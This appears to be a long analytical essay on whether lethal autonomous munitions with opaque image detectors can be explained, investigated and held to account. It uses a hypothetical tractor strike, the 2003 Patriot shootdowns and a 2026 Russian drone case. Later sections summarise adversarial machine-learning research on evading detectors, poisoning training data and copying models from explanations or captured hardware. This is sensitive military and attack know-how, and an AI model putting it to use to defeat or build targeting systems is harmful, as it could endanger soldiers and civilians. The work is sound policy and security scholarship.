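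If the munition kills a family on a tractor, the commander can explain why she launched it, what risk she knew about and what advantage she expected. She cannot explain why it dived at the tractor instead of the tank beside it. The relatives have some claim to that explanation too. Someone refused a loan by a bank's software can use an explanation to contest the decision. The relatives cannot reverse a death, but an explanation could tell them whether the army should have foreseen the mistake and whether it could happen again.

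This is the best argument for explaining individual strikes. It does not require an explanation before launch, since engineers could spend months on one afterwards. It is strongest for strikes that harmed people who were not lawful targets. An unfaithful explanation would be worse than none, because it would give the relatives a confident but untrue answer. If the engineers do not know why the weapon struck, it would be more respectful to admit that, pay compensation and suspend the weapon.

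Someone could reply that an army should not take on a duty it knows it cannot fulfil, just as nobody should borrow money they cannot repay, so it should not use a munition whose mistakes it expects to be unable to explain. The reply has some force, but it would also count against many ordinary weapons. Armies fire artillery knowing that they will never be able to tell some families why a particular shell fell short. A critic who objects only to learned models would have to show that their unexplained errors are more common or easier to avoid.

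### Are soldiers any easier to explain?

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Nathan Gabriel Wood points out that we trust other people without being able to see into their minds. Armies do this when they let soldiers decide whether to kill. If this opacity does not disqualify a soldier from making that decision, it is hard to see why opacity alone should disqualify a weapon.

People are also poor at explaining themselves. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the rightmost pair, but none mentioned its position when asked why they chose it. A soldier's sincere account of why he fired may be no more accurate than a heat map of what influenced a machine's decision.

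A commander can ask a soldier before a mission what he would do if he saw a tractor near a tank, and correct him if he has misunderstood. Nobody can question an autonomous munition this way, but engineers can test it more thoroughly than they could test a soldier. They can show its detector the same tractor from a thousand angles and record every score, whereas a soldier would get tired and remember the earlier pictures.

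A bigger difference is that soldiers share concepts with their commanders. A soldier who has only seen tanks on mud knows that a tank on sand is still a tank, so his record in one place is a good guide to how he will do in another. When he goes wrong, the cause is often fear, exhaustion or anger, which his commander understands and can watch for. The detector may fail because of a texture that no commander would think about. This weakens the comparison considerably, because the defence of opaque weapons depends on their being predictable, and soldiers are often more predictable than detectors in new places.

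A court can punish a soldier, which deters others and expresses blame, but it cannot punish a detector. This difference matters less than it may seem, because a court can still punish a commander or a manufacturer for carelessness, and engineers can correct a fault in every copy of a model at once. The drawback is that every copy has the same faults, so a thousand munitions with identical model weights may all attack the same type of hay baler, whereas a thousand soldiers would make different mistakes.

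### Wood's case against relying on explanation

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations help the people who design and repair weapons far more than the people who use them, though he does not oppose research on explainable AI. He considers different kinds of system, assuming that armies act in good faith and set their weapons to miss some targets rather than hit the wrong ones.

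Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, so explainable AI is irrelevant to them. Others use programs simple enough to read. Some are opaque but operate in settings where Wood thinks mistakes are unlikely, such as the AI pilots that beat humans in simulated dogfights run by DARPA.

That leaves opaque weapons whose mistakes could kill the wrong people. If such a weapon has no supervisor, Wood writes, explanations have "zero value during deployments" because nobody is there to read them. An explanation before launch wouldn't help either. It would have to list the angles, temperatures, lighting and other factors that might affect the weapon's decisions, and the list would be either too long to use or too short to be representative.

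If the weapon does have a supervisor, Wood raises the usual objections that explanations can mislead and that supervisors lack the time to read them in combat. He also fears that armies will assume that training on one system qualifies a person to use a similar one, or will treat explainability as a "check box" that makes a weapon acceptable. He concludes that safe use depends mainly on people who know a particular system well enough to predict when it will fail.

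Most of this applies to the munition, and the experiments on misleading explanations support Wood's worries about supervisors. His argument about explanations before launch is less convincing because he considers only lists of factors. An explanation can also be short, general and useful, such as "This detector relies on the ground." Engineers would discover this in the workshop, and a commander sent to a desert would act on it there.

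His confidence about air combat is also hard to reconcile with his own example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew mistook an airliner for a fighter. The assumption of good faith leaves out a major reason outsiders want explanations, which is that they doubt the army's good faith.

### Handlers and their judgement

Wood thinks soldiers should work with opaque systems the way a handler works with a military dog. The handler can't read the dog's mind but can tell from small signs when it is about to misbehave. An animal psychologist may understand dogs in general much better but be worse at predicting what this one will do.

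*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (July 2026) describes what the relationship between handlers and a model would require. Handlers would join while engineers were still training the model, study its data and mistakes, and try to trick it to find its limits. In the field, they would decide whether using it was lawful, refuse to use it if it was not, and bear responsibility for the results. Afterwards, they would help diagnose faults and have a say in any retraining.

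The munition would be difficult to handle because it destroys itself in its first attack. The handler would have to learn how the model shared by all the copies behaves. Wood similarly suggests pairing soldiers with a program that can move between machines, partly because soldiers become attached to the machines themselves. He cites one who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. But retraining may change the model's behavior, and the handler's experience with the old version could then mislead him.

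A dog also gives signs while it works, whereas the munition gives few, and none if the radio link fails. Keeping the link open carries a risk too. Hepworth and colleagues warn that constant observation and the ability to intervene give an enemy more to attack. The number of systems is another obstacle. Wood wants a dedicated handler for each system or small group, but notes that the United States planned to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years.

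Familiarity is also a poor guide to rare faults. A handler who watches 500 practice runs is almost certain to see a fault that occurs once in 100 runs, but has only a 39% chance of seeing one that occurs once in 1,000. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that people should trust intuition only if it was formed in surroundings regular enough to learn from and with good feedback. Both conditions are often missing on a battlefield, even though training can provide them.

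Wood accepts that novel environments will always be a problem, and expects good handlers to know that they cannot be sure what a system will do there. If the munition is moved from farmland to desert, the handler's experience gives him a reason not to launch it, but does not let him predict what it would hit. The relationship works in unfamiliar conditions only if handlers recognise them and have the authority to refuse a launch.

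In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, also from July 2026, Wood and Andrew Rebera start from the rule that a commander should not use an opaque system. But they treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and stress use up, so a commander may make an exception if she would otherwise run out of it before making critical decisions, and if neither simpler systems nor subordinates can relieve her. Even then, she needs a minimal understanding of how the system works, what mistakes it might make and how severe they would be. The less she knows, the tighter the limits she should set, and her superiors should take the decision away from her if she is unfit to make it.

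Wood and Rebera imagine a meter of a commander's mental energy that runs from 100 to 0. A commander who has delegated decisions to an opaque system should end the day close to 0, because otherwise she delegated more than she needed to. This standard discourages lazy reliance on machines, but it leaves her nothing in reserve for a surprise and requires her to judge her own fatigue accurately when she is tired.

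Wood and Rebera's proposal also raises a moral difficulty, because overload explains why a commander wants help but not why a farmer should bear the risk. Their example of interceptors that launch automatically at incoming missiles is much easier to justify than a munition that searches a valley with a road through it. The proposal is reasonable because they offer judgement as only one layer of safety among several. A commander's good judgement can prevent a launch onto sand, but the weapon's error rate would still be unknown.

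### Objections that a full explanation would not answer

Suppose that engineers could establish, after every dive, exactly why the detector's score passed the threshold. That would satisfy some critics but not others.

| Objection | What would answer it | Would explaining every strike be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The commander has no good reason to believe the attack is permissible | Predictable behaviour in the conditions of use | No, though past explanations may improve her predictions |
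| Nobody knew enough to be responsible | Known risks and a person who accepts them | No, for the same reason |
| Relatives receive no reasons | The commander's reasons and a faithful account of the strike | Yes, if the commander also gives her reasons |
| Nobody decided that this person should die | A human decision about each target | No |
| Machines cannot act for moral reasons | A human decision about each target | No |
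| The weapon disrespects those it kills | Not using it | No |

Sparrow thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who gets killed. The same objection can be made against the munition, because the commander chose an area and a class of target but not the particular vehicle. A perfect explanation of the detector would not change that.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that moral reasoning cannot be reduced to a code and that machines cannot act for the right reasons. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both their argument and Sparrow's. A full explanation of the munition would support their claim about machines, since it would mention edges and textures and nothing about why anyone deserved to be attacked. But a bullet does not act for reasons either, so the objection works only if the munition, and not the commander,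 is the one that kills.

Sparrow makes a similar concession about respect in a later article, *Robots and respect*. The claim that autonomous weapons disrespect the enemy's humanity is strongest if the robot itself is seen as the killer. If the weapon is only a tool people use to kill, the claim rests on conventions about what respect requires. Sparrow still thinks those conventions are enough to require a prohibition. A reply with the same title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), denies that autonomous weapons differ in this way from weapons that most people accept. Making the detector readable would not settle the dispute, because if the objection from respect covers every weapon that selects its own targets, it also covers the simple anti-radiation missile, whose targeting rule any engineer can read.

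## Can a mistaken or unlawful strike be explained afterwards?

An army may owe the victims' relatives an explanation of a mistaken strike, but the explosion that kills the victims also destroys the munition's camera and computer. Any later account of the strike therefore depends largely on what the army recorded before the explosion.

### What an investigator has to reconstruct

To tell whether the detector, the operator or the commander went wrong, an investigator needs records of six things.

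| What she needs | Record that would supply it | How the army could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A stored copy of the weights, and a launch log that identifies the version | Engineers overwrite the old weights when they retrain |
| Sensor input | The exact frames that the detector processed | The munition explodes before sending them |
| Settings | The threshold, target class, search area and time limit at launch | A technician resets them for the next launch |
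| Orders | The written order, with the traffic count and weather report behind it | The commander gives the order by voice |
| What the operator saw | A timed recording of his screen | The unit keeps the video but not the boxes and warnings drawn over it |
| Output | Every object's score, and the moment the dive began | The software stores only "target attacked" |

The frames are the hardest to keep, because the munition has to transmit them before impact. An uncompressed frame of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, at one byte per pixel, is 8 million bits. Sending it over a radio link that carries a million bits per second would take 8 seconds, which may be longer than the dive. A cut-out of 300 by 300 pixels around the object would take about 0.7 seconds. Neither will get through if the enemy jams the link.

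Keeping the right model version is much easier. The army can store every version and write a hash into each launch log. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and changing even one weight would change it, so the investigator can check that she is testing the model that flew. (Sealed records of this kind might also be useful in arms control.)

A manufacturer's ownership of the records can obstruct an investigation as much as their physical loss. If the manufacturer holds the logs and the model's weights, the army may need its permission to investigate the army's own strike, and the company may fear that the findings will lose it the next contract. The army can avoid this only by securing access to the records in the original contract.

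Sometimes nobody has any of these records. In June 2026, the Ukrainian drone maker Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy described a battlefield test from about two years earlier. According to Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), a Lithuanian account of a New Scientist report, a unit near Bakhmut sent quadcopters 3 to 5 km towards the front line to find and attack targets using an AI model. The drones had no radio link and sent back no video. The unit then flew piloted drones over the area, found several dead soldiers and a truck, and concluded that the autonomous drones had hit them. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports ten drones and two dead soldiers.

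Kokhanovskyy supplied the technology but did not take part in the test, so even this account is second-hand. If one of the dead had been a villager, or a soldier trying to surrender, nobody could have found out how the model had classified him.

### The Patriot inquiries

The most informative public inquiries into weapons that misidentified their targets concern older software. On 22 March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry, which had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses.

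The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery because of its flight profile and because it had not replied to identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer with a code. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the data the Patriot analysed. The Tornado had just begun its descent towards its base, which fitted the profile of an anti-radiation missile.

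The board traced the error to the classification criteria, which were very broad because engineers had written them to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

It also found many other causes. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit instruments may not have displayed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. They also lacked the codes for one of the IFF modes, possibly for the same reason. They had about a minute to decide, much longer than the ten seconds in Puscas's account, but they had been trained to fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified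 it. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had also spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to follow other air traffic.

According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the American inquiry instead emphasised the failure of the aircraft's IFF, which US Central Command said had led the Patriot to misidentify the jet. Central Command also found that the Patriot crew had followed their procedures and had not been negligent, and nobody was disciplined. The British minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

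On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Two batteries had misidentified the jet as an incoming Iraqi missile, and soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Central Command published only a summary of the findings, which did not explain why the batteries misidentified the jet. The summary came out more than 20 months after the shootdown because the commanding general had asked for a review, according to a Washington Post article reposted in the AI Incident Database.

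The public therefore knows in some detail why a Patriot misclassified the Tornado, but not why two batteries misclassified the F/A-18. The difference comes from what the US military chose to keep secret. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, studied the Patriot's performance in the war and also kept its full report classified. In its public summary, the board named combat identification and situational awareness as two of the main shortfalls.

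### What could the board have found in a learned model?

The British board listed eight contributory factors, and only one was the classification criteria. The others were the rules of engagement, the crew's doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, its IFF procedures, the Tornado's IFF, the airspace routes and the instructions to aircrew. The board could have found these other seven in the same way if the Patriot had used a learned classifier.

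The criteria would have been harder to investigate if a model had learned them from data. An engineer could read the written criteria, see that the Tornado met them, work out which other aircraft would too, and propose tighter ones. With a learned model, the board could have fed in variations of the recorded track, for instance with a shallower descent or an added IFF reply, until the classification changed. It might also have discovered that the training data included missiles from all over the world, which is similar to its real finding. But it could not have been sure that these examples caused the error unless engineers removed them, retrained the model and tested whether it still misclassified the Tornado. They would also have had to test whether the retrained model had begun to miss real missiles.

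So opacity would have affected one of the eight findings, though an important one. The board was confident in blaming the criteria because it could read them.

### Replaying the munition's last frame

Suppose the munition dives at a tractor pulling a hay baler across a wet field, and the army has the last frame. Engineers run that frame through the same version of the detector that the munition carried. The score for "armoured vehicle" is 0.62, above the threshold of 0.55. This shows that the detector makes the error on an undamaged computer, without jamming or a mechanical fault. The engineers then edit the frame.

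| Picture | Score | Would the munition dive? |
|---|---|---|
| As stored | 0.62 | Yes |
| Baler's metal arm erased | 0.41 | No |
| Mud replaced with dry grass | 0.50 | No |
| Tractor repainted from green to red | 0.60 | Yes |

The replay suggests that the munition would not have attacked if either the arm or the mud had been absent, and that the paint hardly mattered. This is useful, but it doesn't establish why the detector erred. The arm may have raised the score because it looks like a gun barrel, or because its shadow makes the vehicle look longer. The editing itself may also have lowered the score, as can happen with any counterfactual. The engineers tested only the changes they thought of, one picture at a time, whereas a readable rule covers every case.

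The engineers could also run the same version of the detector on 300 archived pictures of balers, which would tell the investigator more about who was at fault. If it scores 2 of them above the threshold, the error was rare and the original trials could easily have missed it. If it scores 90 above the threshold, anyone who had tested it on balers would have noticed. The engineers still can't say why the detector confuses balers with armour, but the investigator can ask why nobody tested it on farm machinery.

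The stored frame has to be exactly what the detector processed. The radio link probably compresses video, and compression alone can move a picture's score across the decision threshold, as it did in Kuturin and colleagues' tests. If a compressed copy of the baler scored 0.53, the engineers might wrongly conclude that the detector did not cause the error.

### What can outsiders learn from wreckage?

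Investigators from the other side usually have no logs. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and Ukrainian officials say the drone was fully autonomous. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation that revealed the case. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* also report the case, but both rely on the same investigation and so do not independently confirm it.

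Several findings suggest that the drones were autonomous. They had cameras but no antennas to communicate with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which are powerful enough to recognise objects in video. The module from the fatal drone was not encrypted, so they could view its stored images of the terrain and examine code that, they said, showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack. They believe an operator sent it towards the petrol station, where it was to pick a final target such as propane tanks.

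The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering. They do not show that the drone chose a target, since it could have used the terrain images to fly to a fixed point. The code is better evidence that it did, but it shows only what the software could do. Only a record of the final frames and scores could show which object the drone had selected, and the published accounts mention no such record.

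Most of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which is a party to the war. Nvidia confirmed that the modules in the newspaper's photographs were its own, but the photographs show two other drones that had failed to explode. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the article. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes a similar inference about another Russian drone, the V2U. Analysts there also had observations of how the drones behaved in combat, which helps to show that the drones use the abilities their hardware gives them.

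The deaths may have had little to do with target recognition. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. If so, even a perfect explanation of how it recognises propane tanks would not explain why these three people died. The more important questions are why someone sent it to a petrol station in a city, and what they knew about its ability to fly between buildings. Investigators cannot answer them from the wreckage. The RAF board could ask the American side such questions because the two countries were allies, but Ukraine has no comparable access to the Russian unit. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) calls for international agreement on who has the authority to investigate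 such incidents, but a state at war would have little reason to let those investigators in.

### Who has to investigate, and who can be blamed?

International humanitarian law requires commanders to prevent violations by their forces and to report alleged war crimes to the authorities, who must investigate. The duty to investigate applies to suspected violations, and a mistaken strike is not necessarily one. An army could therefore call the tractor strike an accident and decline to investigate, even though only an investigation can establish whether it was an accident.

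Miller, a US Army lawyer, argues in *Command Responsibility* that these duties create a design requirement for autonomous weapons. Commanders must be able to understand a weapon's limits, restrict where and when it operates, and effectively investigate why it did something unexpected. A munition that leaves no records would fail the last condition. Artillery shells leave no records either, but a gunner decides where to aim them, and his firing data preserve that decision. An autonomous munition selects its target on board, so if it sends nothing back, the evidence of that choice is destroyed.

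Convicting someone is harder than finding out what happened, because most war crimes require intent or knowledge. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a person must mean to cause a result or be aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. A commander who launches into the valley with 500 civilian vehicles has a 34% chance of hitting one, which is far from certain. If nobody has told her about the detector's weaknesses, she may not know even that risk. The Yugoslav war crimes tribunal accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Prosecutors might do better under that standard, but they would still have to prove that she knew of the risk and took it anyway.

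Knowledge is easier to prove for a series of launches. If the commander launches 20 munitions into valleys like this one, the chance that none of them hits a civilian vehicle is $0.655^{20}$, or about 1 in 4,700, and the expected number hit is about seven. If she has seen the error rates, she can hardly claim that she expected no such deaths. Her knowledge alone would not make her guilty, since the law tolerates some incidental harm, but prosecutors could use it to argue that the attacks were indiscriminate or the expected harm excessive.

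Command responsibility has a lower standard. A commander is liable for her forces' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Miller adds that she must seek out reasonably available information, and that the doctrine extends to the most senior commanders and civilian leaders. But the doctrine covers crimes by subordinates, and the munition is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. If no person intended or knowingly risked the deaths, there may be no crime for the commander to be responsible for.

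West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, is more optimistic. She argues that command responsibility and state responsibility are together sufficient, provided armed forces have predictable systems, trained users and discipline. State responsibility fills part of the gap, because a state can owe compensation even if no individual is guilty. But an opaque weapon may not be predictable. Homeland Security Newswire describes how responsibility for an error by a weapon that keeps learning could be spread among the commander, the operator, the developer, the engineers who trained the model and the authority that certified it. Each might have known too little to be guilty.

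Negligence law is easier to satisfy. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) says that a defendant need only have foreseen the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen, so an AI system's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. On that reasoning, an army that fields a detector with known error rates could not excuse the tractor strike by saying that nobody had considered balers. However, many courts refuse to hear negligence claims about combat.

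The Patriot cases suggest that a readable rule does not guarantee accountability. The RAF board identified the faulty criteria. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the Defense Science Board called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and wondered why it had never received a robust fix. Central Command still found no negligence in the Tornado case, because it judged the crew by whether they had followed the rules. Holding someone responsible for the rules themselves would have meant examining the people who wrote and approved them.

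An investigation also changes what the next commander can be expected to know. Once engineers have reported that the detector mistakes balers for armour on wet ground, a commander who launches over farmland at harvest time should have known the risk. But the report has to reach her in time. The British inquiry into the Tornado took 12 months, partly because investigators had trouble getting American technical data in a compatible format (Public Accounts Committee, *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report*). The US Navy took about a year to publish its investigation of a 2024 case in which a cruiser mistook an American jet for an anti-ship missile (The War Zone, *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*). The two fatal Patriot shootdowns in 2003 were only 11 days apart. An army that waits for a full explanation before restricting a weapon may therefore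 repeat the mistake many times. A replay of the last frame could give it a reason to stop launches over farmland within days.

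## What does an adversary gain when a system is explained?

Suppose that after the tractor strike, the army stops launching the munition over farmland and publishes the reason. Farmers, legislators and allied armies can use that information, but so can the enemy, by parking its tanks on farms. How much the army gives away depends on what it discloses, which could be anything from the munition's existence to the weights of its detector.

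### What each kind of disclosure gives away

Knowing that the munition exists tells the enemy that it needs a defence against drones that work without a radio link, but not which defence would work. Stimson Center's *Balancing Secrecy and Oversight*, which is about American arms transfers, argues that even advance warning of a new capability doesn't make countermeasures easy to develop, because they take time and require much wider intelligence. An army could not hide the munition for long, because, as the trade outlet Airforce Technology points out, using a technology leaves traces that a clever adversary can use to imitate or defeat it. After the first few strikes, keeping the munition's existence secret mostly keeps the army's own public uninformed.

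An army can publish its rules for using the munition in general terms or with exact figures. An enemy gains little from learning that the munition attacks only armoured vehicles and that commanders may not launch it in heavy traffic. Exact limits are more useful to the enemy. If the rules allow no more than 50 civilian vehicles for every 10 armoured ones, an enemy willing to endanger civilians could move its 10 tanks next to a road carrying 60 civilian vehicles to prevent a launch.

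Test results differ in the same way. An enemy can act on the result for camouflage nets, but not on the overall error rates. An enemy that learns that nets cut the share of armoured vehicles the system finds from 95% to 19% can protect most of its tanks cheaply, and civilians face a greater risk as a result.

The operating envelope includes conditions such as haze, sand and snow. An enemy can't produce snow, but it can wait for snow before moving its tanks. The most valuable weaknesses to an enemy are those it can exploit cheaply at any time, so the result about nets is more sensitive than most facts about weather.

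The training pictures would show the enemy which of its vehicles the engineers never photographed. The enemy could also use them to train a similar detector to practise on. If the engineers collect new pictures from places the enemy can reach, it could plant misleading ones. This is called data poisoning. The US standards agency NIST (2025) covers it in its taxonomy of attacks on learned models, along with evasion, which means deceiving a finished model.

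An explanation of a single strike covers only one picture, but explanations of several strikes may reveal a cue that the detector relies on generally, such as the ground. An enemy would learn the most from the detector's weights, because it could use them to run trials on its own vehicles and work out many of the test results that the army had classified.

### Full access, query access and no access

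To deceive the detector, an enemy has to change a scene so that the score ends up on the wrong side of the threshold. It can lower the score of a tank or raise the score of a decoy, and it has to guess less if it knows which features affect the score. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of access to a model:

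- **Full access.** The attacker has the weights and can calculate which changes move the score most. For a frame of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, one calculation gives the score's sensitivity to each of the million pixels.
- **Query access.** The attacker can submit pictures and see the model's output, but not the weights. Each query gives one answer, so the attacker has to work by trial and error.
- **No access.** The attacker finds a deception that works on a stand-in model and hopes that it also works on the real one. It often does, because models that learn from similar pictures tend to pick up similar cues.

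Fenaux and colleagues consider attacks without access to the target model the most realistic threat, since owners guard their weights and can limit the number of queries. They tested nine such attacks using 181 image models, some of which engineers had hardened by training or modifying them to resist deception. The attacks worked better when the attacker's stand-in model and the target were both hardened or both ordinary. Against ordinary models, ordinary stand-ins reduced accuracy by 49 percentage points more than the best hardened stand-in on one set of pictures, and by 25 points more on another. Against hardened models, even the weakest hardened stand-in reduced accuracy more than ordinary ones did, but only by about 5 points on the first set and 2 on the second.

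Just knowing whether an army has hardened its detector can therefore help an enemy. On average, an attacker loses far more by wrongly assuming that a model is hardened than by wrongly assuming that it is ordinary, so an army that announces a hardened detector probably gives away fairly little. But if armies with hardened detectors announce them, an enemy can take silence to mean that a detector is ordinary.

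These percentages do not predict battlefield results. The attacks changed digital images by amounts too small for a person to notice. An enemy cannot edit the munition's frames, so it has to alter real objects, which the camera records from changing angles and through dust. However, the alterations do not need to be invisible and can be as obvious as a camouflage net.

### Explanations as leaks

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, showed that explanations can give away the model itself. The simplest case is a model that multiplies each pixel $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

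$$f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i,\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=w_i$$

The simplest heat maps are based on the model's gradient. In a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so a single gradient reveals the whole model. An attacker who sees only scores needs one query per pixel, or 784 for a 28-by-28-pixel image.

Larger networks are harder to copy. Milli and colleagues needed only 10 queries that returned gradients to make a 95% accurate copy of a small network that reads handwritten digits, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only the network's answer. For two deeper networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Smoothing the gradients to produce cleaner heat maps gave almost no protection against copying.

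Explanations can also reveal what data a model was trained on. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) asked whether an attacker who has a picture can tell if it was in the training set. Training pushes the boundary between classes away from the training pictures, and pictures near the boundary tend to get explanations with widely varying values. An explanation with unusually even values therefore suggests that the picture was in the set. Another type of explanation shows the training examples that most influenced an output. By repeatedly requesting these explanations, Shokri and colleagues could reconstruct almost the entire training set in some cases.

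Unusual examples were the most exposed. For an army, a rare photograph of a new enemy tank would be such an example. An enemy who confirmed that the army had the photograph might be able to identify the agent who took it.

Recent work has found many more leaks but no simple rule about which explanations are dangerous. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"; Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies. In one, an attacker with gradient explanations copied an image classifier to 81% accuracy using 2.5 million queries instead of 20 million. In another, explanations improved the copies by less than 2 percentage points on two easy image sets and by 7 to 9 points on two harder ones. A third attack, which used explanations to choose its queries, failed on images because scores for individual pixels were not informative enough. *Cutpurse* (2026), a study of copying models of tabular data, cites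 work in which explanations also reduced the number of queries needed to deceive a model.

Heat maps can reveal the image they explain. Oksuz and colleagues describe attackers who reconstructed images better from a heat map and the model's output than from the output alone. If an army published the heat map of a strike but withheld the camera frame, an enemy might recover part of the frame and learn something about the munition's camera.

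Readable models, such as decision trees, can also expose their training data. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), another review, reports a study in which attackers identified training examples more successfully in these models than in opaque ones.

Defences against one kind of leak may do little about another. The techniques in *DeepLeak* (2026), which include masking parts of an explanation and adding noise, reduced leakage about training examples by 46.5% to 95% with little loss of usefulness, according to Oksuz and colleagues. But in a study of model copying, distorting the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. Oksuz and colleagues also caution that researchers sometimes credit explanations with gains that come partly from a better attack. One attack on training data beat older ones by a wide margin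 even when it used no explanations.

### What would an enemy see in a war?

In many of these experiments, the attacker sends inputs to a service and gets an explanation back for each one, but an enemy cannot query the munition this way. *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) warns that an intruder on a military network could copy models by querying them, but the risk is greater for networked decision-support systems than for a munition in flight.

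Some of the other routes that Oksuz and colleagues list are more plausible in war. An attacker may steal a report written for someone else, have inside access, or use a general explanation that the owner has published. A leaked investigation report would contain far too few heat maps to copy the detector, but if the investigators wrote that the detector relies on the ground, the enemy would have a useful hint without doing any mathematics. Laboratory studies probably exaggerate how much a few explanations would help an enemy copy a weapon's model, and they do not measure how much the enemy could learn by reading the explanations.

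Capture is a more realistic way to get the model itself. If 1% of munitions land intact without exploding, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 will. If the detector were unencrypted, as the module in the Russian drone at Zaporizhzhia was, an adversary would get the weights from the first intact munition it captured. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, lists studies in which researchers extracted models from ordinary phone apps.

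Encryption helps, but an attacker may still try to infer the weights from the computer's power use. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, simulated this attack with perfect measurements. Recovering the key of AES, a standard cipher, took fewer than 10 measurements. A usable copy of a simple eight-layer network took 5,000 and one of VGG-11 took 20,000, while 200,000 were not enough for ResNet-18. With realistic noise, even the first layer of a network took more than ten million. Copying the exact weights of a modern detector this way is therefore impractical for now.

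However, an enemy that captures a working munition may not need the model's weights. It can show the camera its own vehicles and observe the response. Encryption then keeps the enemy from reading the model but not from testing it, and the army that built the munition can't limit the number of tests unless it designed the munition to erase its model or lock itself after landing. There seems to be no public case of an army studying a captured detector and using what it learned to deceive other detectors, but this is only weak reassurance because an army that succeeded would have good reason to keep quiet.

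### The case against secrecy of design

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Its designers should assume that the enemy knows everything except the key, a short secret that users can change. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) describes how this became the standard view in computer security. It argues against relying on secrecy as the main protection, because the flaws remain in the system and the owner has a false sense of security. It accepts that hiding a design can make attacks harder, and it does not ask owners to disclose every detail.

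*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) supports this view with game theory. In the model, good hackers report flaws so that the owner can fix them, while bad hackers exploit them. Examining a closed system takes resources that examining an open one does not. Bad hackers usually gain more from finding a flaw, so they are more willing to spend those resources.

Suppose three good and three bad hackers of equal skill search an open system for a flaw. One of the good hackers will find it first half the time. If closing the system deters two of the good hackers and none of the bad ones, that chance falls to one in four. Park and Park prove that with enough hackers, a good one is more likely to find a flaw first in an open system than in a closed one.

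An enemy at war would do almost anything to examine the munition, so secrecy deters university researchers much more than enemy engineers. This part of the argument applies well to the munition. But the proof also assumes that at least some good hackers can examine the open system for free. Outsiders would have no detector to test if the army published the munition's design without the weights. Publishing the weights would let them test the detector on their own pictures, but it would also give the enemy full access.

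An army can get many of the benefits of outside testing by hiring testers and giving them security clearance. In the example, if nine hired testers join the one remaining good hacker, there is a 77% chance that one of the ten finds the flaw before any of the three bad hackers does. The army must then fix the flaws they find, and the Patriot's known identification problem shows that this does not always happen.

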